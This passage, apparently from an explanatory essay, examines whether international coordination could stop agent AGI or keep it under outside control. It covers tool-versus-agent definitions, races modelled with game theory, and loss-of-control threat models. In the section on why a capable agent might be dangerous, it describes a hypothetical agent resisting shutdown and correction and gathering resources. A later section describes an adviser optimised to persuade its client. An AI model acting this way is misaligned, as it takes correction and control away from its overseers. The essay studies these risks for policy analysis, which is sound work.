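# Could global coordination prevent agent AGI or keep it under outside control?

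## The question and the two arguments behind it

An agent AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work and that chooses and carries out its own actions towards goals over long periods. Some researchers think such a system could escape human control. Some proposals for dealing with that danger rely on agreement among the companies and governments able to build it. They would all agree either not to build it or to run it only under limits that do not depend on the system's own goals, such as a sealed computing environment or an overseer who can switch it off. Each proposal rests on several premises, any of which could fail.

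### Generality and agency

Generality means breadth of ability. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot write a letter; a general system would do well at both, and at tasks new to it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition covers only generality. Planning is among the skills tested, but a system could earn full marks by writing out a good plan and never acting on it.

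Agency means choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal. An everyday chatbot has a good deal of generality but little agency. It can explain a tax form, translate a letter and suggest why a cake sank, but it does nothing between questions. A robot vacuum cleaner has more agency but little generality. Without instructions, it picks its own route, avoids the stairs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low, but it can only clean floors.

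Designers can vary an AI system's autonomy separately from its capability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that "Levels of AGI", a classification from Google DeepMind, grades autonomy separately from performance and generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can keep the same model and tools and change only how much of the work the model does without its user. The step from a general answering system to a general agent may therefore be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. People dispute exactly where a tool becomes an agent, and the answer affects whether anyone could ban agents while keeping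 tools.

### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model contains numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces for any input. Its developers set these weights through an automated process called training, rather than writing the model's behaviour by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

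Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and learns their patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs and penalises others.

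Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Running a finished model also takes compute, but far less for each answer. This difference matters for control because a large training run needs buildings full of expensive chips, which outsiders may be able to notice, while anyone with a copy of the finished weights, which are a file, can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open weights"); others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

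### Why a capable agent might be dangerous

The basic fear is about how an agent would pursue its goal, rather than the goal itself. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that certain steps help with almost any goal, and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) bases its account of the danger largely on that argument. Suppose an agent's goal is to cure a disease. It has a reason to keep running, because the disease will go uncured if somebody switches it off. It has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they would help it find a cure. It also has a reason to resist correction, because if somebody rewrites its goal it will work on something else, which is a bad outcome by the goal it has now. None of this requires malice or a fear of death. A robot vacuum cleaner also keeps itself charged, but nobody worries about it because it can do so little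 else. An agent with the skills of a good programmer and a good negotiator would have many more ways to protect itself and gain resources.

Jenkins, one of the writers whom Sotala and Yampolskiy review, rejects this, holding that a machine will act against people only if somebody programs it to value itself above them. The argument from means is a reply to that objection, since staying switched on helps even an agent that places no value on itself to achieve its goals. The systems companies actually train may not pursue any goal so steadily, though, and Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that the right design might partly avoid these tendencies. They also point out that an AGI could be a threat without being much cleverer than people, because it could copy itself, think faster and coordinate with its copies.

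The outcome that people fear is called loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in Bengio and colleagues' report: one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The argument for this risk is stronger than the evidence that existing systems are heading toward it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates such scenarios as only weakly plausible so far, but still recommends monitoring as models grow more autonomous. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone can find the present evidence weak and still want precautions, because the argument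 is about systems more capable than any studied so far, and the first clear evidence from such a system might arrive too late to act on.

### Three kinds of response

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposed responses into three groups. The first covers what society could do, from ignoring the problem to regulating research to giving up the technology. The second covers external constraints that people place on an AGI to limit the damage it can do, chiefly by confining it or using other AI systems to police it. The third covers safety by internal design, which means building the system so that its own goals and conduct are acceptable, for instance by having it learn human values. Most researchers now call that property alignment. MIRI first issued the survey as a technical report in 2013. In a post on *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of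 the field.

An agreement not to build agent AGI is action by society, and an agreement to build it only under restraint adds constraints from outside. Neither requires anyone to get the system's goals right, so both appeal to people who doubt that alignment research will succeed in time. Scher and colleagues give reasons for this doubt. Training produces a model's weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular choice, so nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have not solved easier problems either. People still find inputs that make models produce what their makers try to prevent ("jailbreaks"), and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should halt progress towards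 superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field) before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research. They admit that they do not fully defend their pessimism about alignment, but their case requires less pessimism, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

The earlier survey from the same institute reached a different conclusion. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured research into safe design as the main solution and supported regulation with reservations. They did not consider giving up AGI a viable option, because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that the world had abandoned for good. That objection still applies to a permanent ban, but it is weaker against the postponement that Scher and colleagues ask for, though they allow that it might last decades.

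### Coordination, and who would have to take part

Coordination means that each party restrains itself because the others do, and on condition that they do. A company that stops training a model out of caution, whatever its rivals do, is acting unilaterally. When a government forbids its companies to train such models, they stop because the law compels them, while developers abroad carry on. Both kinds of restraint may be worth having, and any treaty would need national laws to carry it out, but on their own they leave other developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up, and that a pause by both countries with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next contender caught up. These are rough guesses, but such short delays explain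 why people who want a long halt want a global one.

Coordination need not be unanimous. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and uses sanctions to pressure those that still stay out. Members hold back on the condition that other members do too, while an outsider that gives in to sanctions holds back because it is forced to.

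The conduct of frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, matters most. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Several of their leaders have spoken of catastrophic risk but continue to build; Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him, as Scher and colleagues report. Chip makers such as Nvidia also matter because frontier training needs large numbers of their chips and the supply chain depends on a few firms. Governments already use this dependence against each other. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

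The United States and China are home to most frontier development, so any agreement needs both. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue between them on "superintelligence", which the Trump administration uses to mean AI in general, a much broader sense than the one above. The talks are due to cover testing models before release, and the two governments have agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. According to Bessent's account in Rediff, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, also in Shenzhen, rejected global regulation of AI outright. Other states matter because they could host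 a project that the two powers had forbidden at home, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single country's refusal to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The two arguments

The argument that coordination can prevent agent AGI has four premises:

1. The parties can specify what they forbid, clearly enough to tell it from what they allow.
2. Abstaining is in each party's interest as long as the others abstain, or the parties can make it so.
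3. The parties can see violations in time to act.
4. The parties can stop the violations they see.

If all four hold, the parties can keep agent AGI from being built for as long as they go on holding.

The argument that coordination can keep agent AGI under outside control has three:

1. The constraint holds against the system, including a system that works to get round it.
2. Every developer able to build agent AGI applies the constraint.
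3. The constrained system stays useful enough that nobody abandons the constraint.

Each argument needs all its premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any single premise. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four premises for prevention hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the chance for the three premises of constraint is 0.8³, or about 51%. These probabilities are conditional because one premise can make another more likely. For example, a party that can easily see violations has less to fear from a rival's secret project, and so has more reason to abstain itself. Someone who estimated each premise in isolation and multiplied the results would probably get too low a number.

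The second premise of the argument for constraint repeats most of the argument for prevention, even though constraint looks easier because developers keep part of the benefit. To get every developer to apply a constraint, the parties must specify it, make it worth adopting, detect anyone who drops it and stop them. Failure would also be worse, because the dangerous system would already exist. The other two premises are in tension, because the tighter the constraint, the less the system can do for its owner. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a free-acting AGI would serve its creators better, which makes universal adoption less likely. They report a near consensus that outside constraints might gain some time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one.

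Prevention doesn't require controlling a superhuman system, but it depends more than outside control does on the parties' ability to detect secret development. Several authors in the survey thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large enough to notice, and so far this has been true of frontier training, which uses tens of thousands of chips. Detection may become harder, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for spreading training across many sites and for cheaply training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, both of which make developers less dependent on large central facilities.

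The parties must define a violation before anyone can look for one. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the objection that no clear division exists between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting training compute and some kinds of research. Inspectors can estimate compute, but it doesn't measure generality or agency.

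## Where a tool ends and an agent begins

Parties that want to forbid agent AGI must define it in terms that an inspector or a court can apply to a particular system. A map program that displays routes is clearly a tool, and a system that ran a company for a year without instructions would clearly be an agent, but many systems fall in between. People can also turn some tools into agents with very little work. Karnofsky, Drexler, Bengio and Aguirre have each suggested a boundary between the two.

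### The proposed lines

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished tools from agents by whether they carry out the actions they select. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was criticising the institute now called MIRI. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and displays the result. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and so could leave out the instruction to execute. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them, in which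 case even an AGI could run as a tool.

This fits a route planner better than a language model. A language model produces text, and the same line of text is advice when it appears on a screen and an action when another program runs it as a command. The step Karnofsky wanted to leave out happens outside the model, in whatever someone connects to it.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) draws the line by whether a system's task is bounded. In Drexler's model, "comprehensive AI services", people get the benefits of general intelligence from a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing further systems. For example, a translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, puts out another and stops. Some services, such as self-driving cars, can be agents as long as their tasks stay bounded.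 Drexler wants to avoid a single system that has all the abilities at once, rewrites itself and pursues goals for the world at large. He admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide a system's agency into affordances (what it can do in the world), intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. By goal-directedness they mean preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no preference between outcomes if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires a small one if the training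 counts cats twice as much as dogs.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to agents called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it would return the probability of Y given X. With perfect training, each query would have exactly one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Real training only approximates this, and they treat the remaining error as an important problem in their research plan.

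The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, though they may build systems that lack one of them. This rule comes closest to the definition of agent AGI, and it allows most of the AI that people use every day, including self-driving cars and ordinary chatbots. But it needs a threshold for each of the three properties, and autonomy is probably the hardest to measure because it depends so much on how people set the system up.

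### Hard cases

Suppose somebody writes a short program around a question-answering model. The program prompts the model for what a competent assistant would do next to get a refund from an airline, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. After forty rounds the airline has paid, and no person has chosen any of the steps. The model and the program together fail Karnofsky's test, even though the model passes it on its own because it has only answered questions.

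Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, on purpose or by accident. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm, and withholding the answer if the estimate is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. That seems right, but a treaty that permitted only Scientist AI would also have to specify what people may connect to it.

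Aguirre's rule handles the loop well, because the loop supplies the autonomy that the model lacked. Drexler would ask whether the goal is bounded, as getting a refund is but making as much money as possible is not. He singles out money-maximising agents as an especially difficult problem. But both rules apply to the model and the loop together, and anyone with a copy of the model can write the loop. An effective ban would have to restrict the model itself, which would also take away many tools, or police everyone who might write a few lines of code around it.

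Karnofsky would count an adviser that executes nothing as a tool, even if its client always follows its advice and it effectively runs a hospital. For Drexler, the answer depends on what its developers optimise the advice for. Suppose a plan has value V if the client follows it, and the client follows it with probability p. An adviser optimised for results maximises p × V, so it does better by being persuasive. If one plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of being accepted, while another is worth 7 and has a 90% chance, the expected results are 5 and 6.3. The adviser therefore recommends the worse plan or oversells the better one. Developers can instead optimise the advice for V alone. The adviser then compares 10 with 7 and recommends the better plan, and it gains nothing by being persuasive because p no longer affects the calculation.

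This removes a reason for manipulation, but the client still does whatever the adviser recommends. Drexler also expects competition to favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear, if developers measure success by demand. A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that when people ask a system for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the system itself, which may be the most effective of them. For example, the best plan for cutting a hospital's waiting times might be to let the adviser run the appointments directly, and a client who always follows its recommendations would do so.

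Requiring a person to approve every action would not help here, because the person does approve. An inspector could count how often clients reject the advice, but a client may accept all of it because it is good. Bengio and colleagues address a related problem, forecasts that change what they predict, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. They would ask Scientist AI for an event's probability in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. That keeps the forecast's own effects out of the answer, but people would still act on the answer in the real world.

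*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) examines the possibility that a group of narrow systems might together do what one general agent would do. A trading firm, for example, might use one system to read the news, another to forecast prices, another to write software and another to hand out the work. Each would pass Aguirre's test because none is general, but the group might not. Drexler argues that such a group differs from a single agent in useful ways, since the parts need not share a goal and developers can set some of them to check others. He also warns that linked services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he asks for more research on when this happens. Inspectors who examine systems one at a time will miss what the firm's systems can do together. To inspect connected systems as a whole, they would need a rule for where a system stops, and that rule might cover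 a lot of ordinary business software.

An automated researcher that builds its own successor is an even harder case. Karnofsky thought people could run this kind of self-improvement safely if they ended it after a set number of rounds, or at a chosen level of intelligence, and took the result as a new tool. Drexler would let the research run at full speed while people set its objectives and monitor its results from outside. Both arrangements work only if the people in charge are willing to stop the process.

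Aguirre's rule might allow the researcher, since a system that does only AI research is arguably not general, but the researcher could then build a system that breaks the rule. Drexler accepts that his services could build an AGI agent, and he thinks AGI will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". Bengio and colleagues hope to use Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely. A ban therefore has to cover some AI research as well as finished systems, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does.

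The parties to a treaty could still write a workable ban. Nobody can say exactly when a person becomes mature enough to vote, but countries pick an age and accept the errors. The parties could likewise forbid a broad class of systems, including some harmless ones, to be reasonably sure of covering the dangerous ones. Limits on training compute are one way to do this. So the premise that the parties can specify what they forbid is probably true if they accept a ban that is too wide, but probably false if they want one that fits agent AGI exactly. How much they would give up under a wide ban depends on how much more useful agents are than tools.

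### Why competition favours agents

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument that tools will not last in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The "want" is a joke about economic pressure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent does a given task better than a tool, because it chooses its own actions and the data it learns from.
2. Whoever deploys the better system gains an advantage over those who don't.
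3. So, unless a binding rule stops them, people will turn their tools into agents.

Agents do better partly because they are faster. If a person approves each step, and approval takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example of high-frequency trading, a human overseer who accounts for half the delay limits the speedup to a factor of two. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Branwen says, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the opposing team had made an error.

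Branwen puts more weight on a second advantage, that agents learn better. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs about a thousand of them. If it can choose each test, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and discard half, so it needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On simple problems like this one, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first by predicting the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

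Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do everything a tool can do and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

Many of Branwen's examples involve choices inside the computation, such as which part of a picture to examine, which training example to use next or how long to work on a problem. A system can make all these choices and still only answer questions. AlphaGo had to play games to become superhuman, but its owners could then have used it only to suggest moves to a human player. These examples are good evidence that developers will train models by agent-like methods, but weaker evidence that the finished product has to act on its own.

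The claim that deployers gain is easier to defend. People who ask for directions want to get somewhere, so many would rather have a car that drives itself. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. They think global coordination is the only way out of such a race.

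Drexler accepts part of this. He expects machines to take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading, but he sees little pressure to hand over strategy. Strategic decisions usually allow time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options to choose from. A strategy that people have approved in advance can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. He also sees no compelling reason to build one general agent when a collection of services could do the same work.

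This argument is persuasive about presidents and chief executives, but most work falls between missile defence and grand strategy. A company that wants software written or invoices chased has little reason to approve every step once the error rate is low enough. The market has also moved towards general agents, despite the advantages Drexler saw in specialised services. By early 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were focused mainly on systems that act and plan across almost all human tasks.

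Bengio and colleagues respond to the competitive pressure by trying to reduce what countries would give up by forbidding agents. If Scientist AI could speed up medicine and other research without the dangers of an agent, countries might find it easier to agree to forbid them. But the full version of Scientist AI is still a research plan. It requires a new method of training from scratch, and in the short term the group proposes only to adapt an existing model to judge the risks of other systems' actions. Even a finished Scientist AI would have to compete with agents that do the whole job.

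None of these replies shows that tools would outcompete agents without a rule. Karnofsky considered that somebody might build an agent to gain power over rivals, and he called for security measures to stop them. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. His argument is a good reason to expect that voluntary restraint by a few developers will fail, but it doesn't settle whether a binding agreement could work.

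### How agentic present systems are

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

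METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far past that mark the newest models are. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs, and a long horizon on METR's tasks does not show that a model can do every other kind of work. Even so, the measured horizon grew from minutes to many hours in about three years, which is far more than a 20% error could explain.

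In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders would need to repeat the exercise before anyone could rely much on the exact percentage. If the figure is even roughly right, AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building their successors.

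People disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI. Much of the recent argument concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is one, Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The gap between the scores also matters for a ban, because it shows how much the software around a model can change what the model achieves.

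Companies already sell general models that act on their own for hours, and they are training better ones, so prevention can no longer mean never starting. No measurement yet shows a system that both matches people across most intellectual work and pursues goals over long periods. If the parties draw the line at such a system, prevention means stopping work already under way. If they draw it lower to leave a margin for error, say at any capable general model running in a loop, they also have to undo some of what exists. They could order companies to withdraw their products, but they could not reliably recover every copy of a model with open weights. A wide ban would be the easiest to specify, but it would require undoing more now than in 2012, when Karnofsky could still write that every software application he knew of could run as a tool.

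## Why developers race, and when restraint serves their interest

Developers and governments could agree on exactly what to forbid and still build it, if each expected to do better by breaking the agreement. That expectation depends on the gain from getting ahead, the loss from falling behind and the chance of a catastrophe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps mainly by making people put numbers on all three.

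### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter waits for the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and otherwise goes after the hare.

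The same situation can be either game, depending on the risk. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 60. Racing risks a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If no catastrophe follows, a lone racer gets 100 and the other developer gets 20, while two racers get 50 each. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

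In the low-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one developer races and 30% if both do. In the high-risk case, the chances are 50% and 60%. The table shows a developer's expected payoffs. For example, a lone racer in the low-risk case has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 = 80.

| Developer's choice | Low risk, rival holds back | Low risk, rival races | High risk, rival holds back | High risk, rival races |
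|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 16 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 80 | 35 | 50 | 20 |

At low risk, each developer does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and get 35 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At high risk, each developer does better to make the same choice as its rival. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk from a lone racer passes 40%, because at 40% the expected reward for racing alone is 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60, the same as the reward for mutual restraint.

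In the high-risk case, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the risks were 60% and 70%, that threshold would fall to about 26%. So the more dangerous developers think the race is, the less they need to trust each other to hold back.

The developers may disagree about the danger, though. One that believes the low figures will race whatever its rival does. The rival may believe the high figures, but if it expects the first developer to race, it will race too, because 20 is better than 10. Restraint therefore requires both developers to be worried and each to know that the other is.

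Forty per cent is a high estimate. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, only 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But the example counts a catastrophe as only 20 points worse than coming second, and many people would count human extinction as far worse. If a catastrophe is bad enough, a lower risk can also deter racing. At a 15% risk, for example, racing alone is no longer worthwhile if a catastrophe counts as −167 or lower.

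### How a close rival erodes safety

Developers can also keep going but take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

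Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, its safety level must be slightly below s − d. Its own success is worth 1, so it expects almost s − d.

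The second team stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. A leader that takes more precautions than that will lose its lead.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. If enmity stayed at 1, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to be that safe.

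More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the two best are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, and everyone's capability is public, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

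Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also raise the risk. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows even its own. A leading team that can see a rival just behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing has to plan for the average case, in which a small cut in precautions probably won't decide the race but will make its own AI more dangerous if it wins. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters a lot for winning, but complete ignorance is never riskier than either.

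This is a weak argument for secrecy, because the teams in the calculation have no agreement with each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

If the possible catastrophe is bad enough, one might expect everyone to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In his model the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the two players expect:

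- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of safety is 50%, the cost is 10 and each player loses 200 in a catastrophe. The first player expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the second expects −100. Both players want to be first, even though being first means an expected loss. If each player loses 400 in a catastrophe instead, they expect −160 and −200, and being first is still better by 40.

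Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players race despite an expected loss. In this example it runs from 20 to 220, and doubling the loss from a catastrophe extends it to 420. Fear that a rival's system will be less safe can also speed up the race. A player who thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50% expects to gain another 20 by going first, because it believes this makes the world safer. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

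Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. Two states each choose once, either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which carries no risk. The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, and it can be greater than 1. If the states are equally capable, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, assuming they are fairly sure what building the system would take. When the winner takes everything, the formulas in the paper's appendix then give three ranges:

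- Below a C of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The middle range is an assurance game. The thresholds fall if winning is worth less, or if the states are less sure that anyone can build the system. They also change when one state is ahead. If its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost that racing gives, the weaker state won't join a pause until C reaches about 3.6. When C is somewhat lower, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker state races to catch up.

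A C of 1.6 is a low threshold for a government that believes the risk of extinction is 15%, but few governments may believe that. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These are evidence of worry, but a government gives up much less by setting up an institute than by surrendering a lead. Pausing also looks attractive in the model because one state still wins, and does so safely, after a mutual pause. A ban lasting decades would offer less. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

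*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and the risk may grow as that gap widens. The companies can race at full speed or "pace" by keeping level with safety research.

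In this model, companies race when the risk of disaster is low, racing and pacing are both stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Suppose each unit of capability raises a company's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5, so pacing together is better if the disaster rate from racing is above 0.5. A company whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the rival keeps gaining on it. Perpetual racing therefore stops being stable only when the disaster rate is above 1. The companies count a disaster only as lost profits, and they would have more reason to slow down if they also cared about the harm to other people.

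The models' conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether a rival might hold back. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, so a player can only choose between being first and being second. Suppose the players in his example could also both wait, and would each get 0 if they did. A player who deployed while the rival waited would get −60, or −160 if the loss from a catastrophe were 400. The size of the catastrophe would then affect the choice, and the game would be an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

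Tan contrasts his model, in which the race is already under way, with an earlier RAND Corporation model, in which the players decide beforehand whether to cooperate. The results don't contradict each other, since they are about different situations. Waiting together is probably easiest while neither side is close to finishing, and hardest when one of them believes that a few more weeks of work would decide the race.

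### The case for racing, and a reply

People who want their country to race usually doubt that its rivals will wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their case as four claims:

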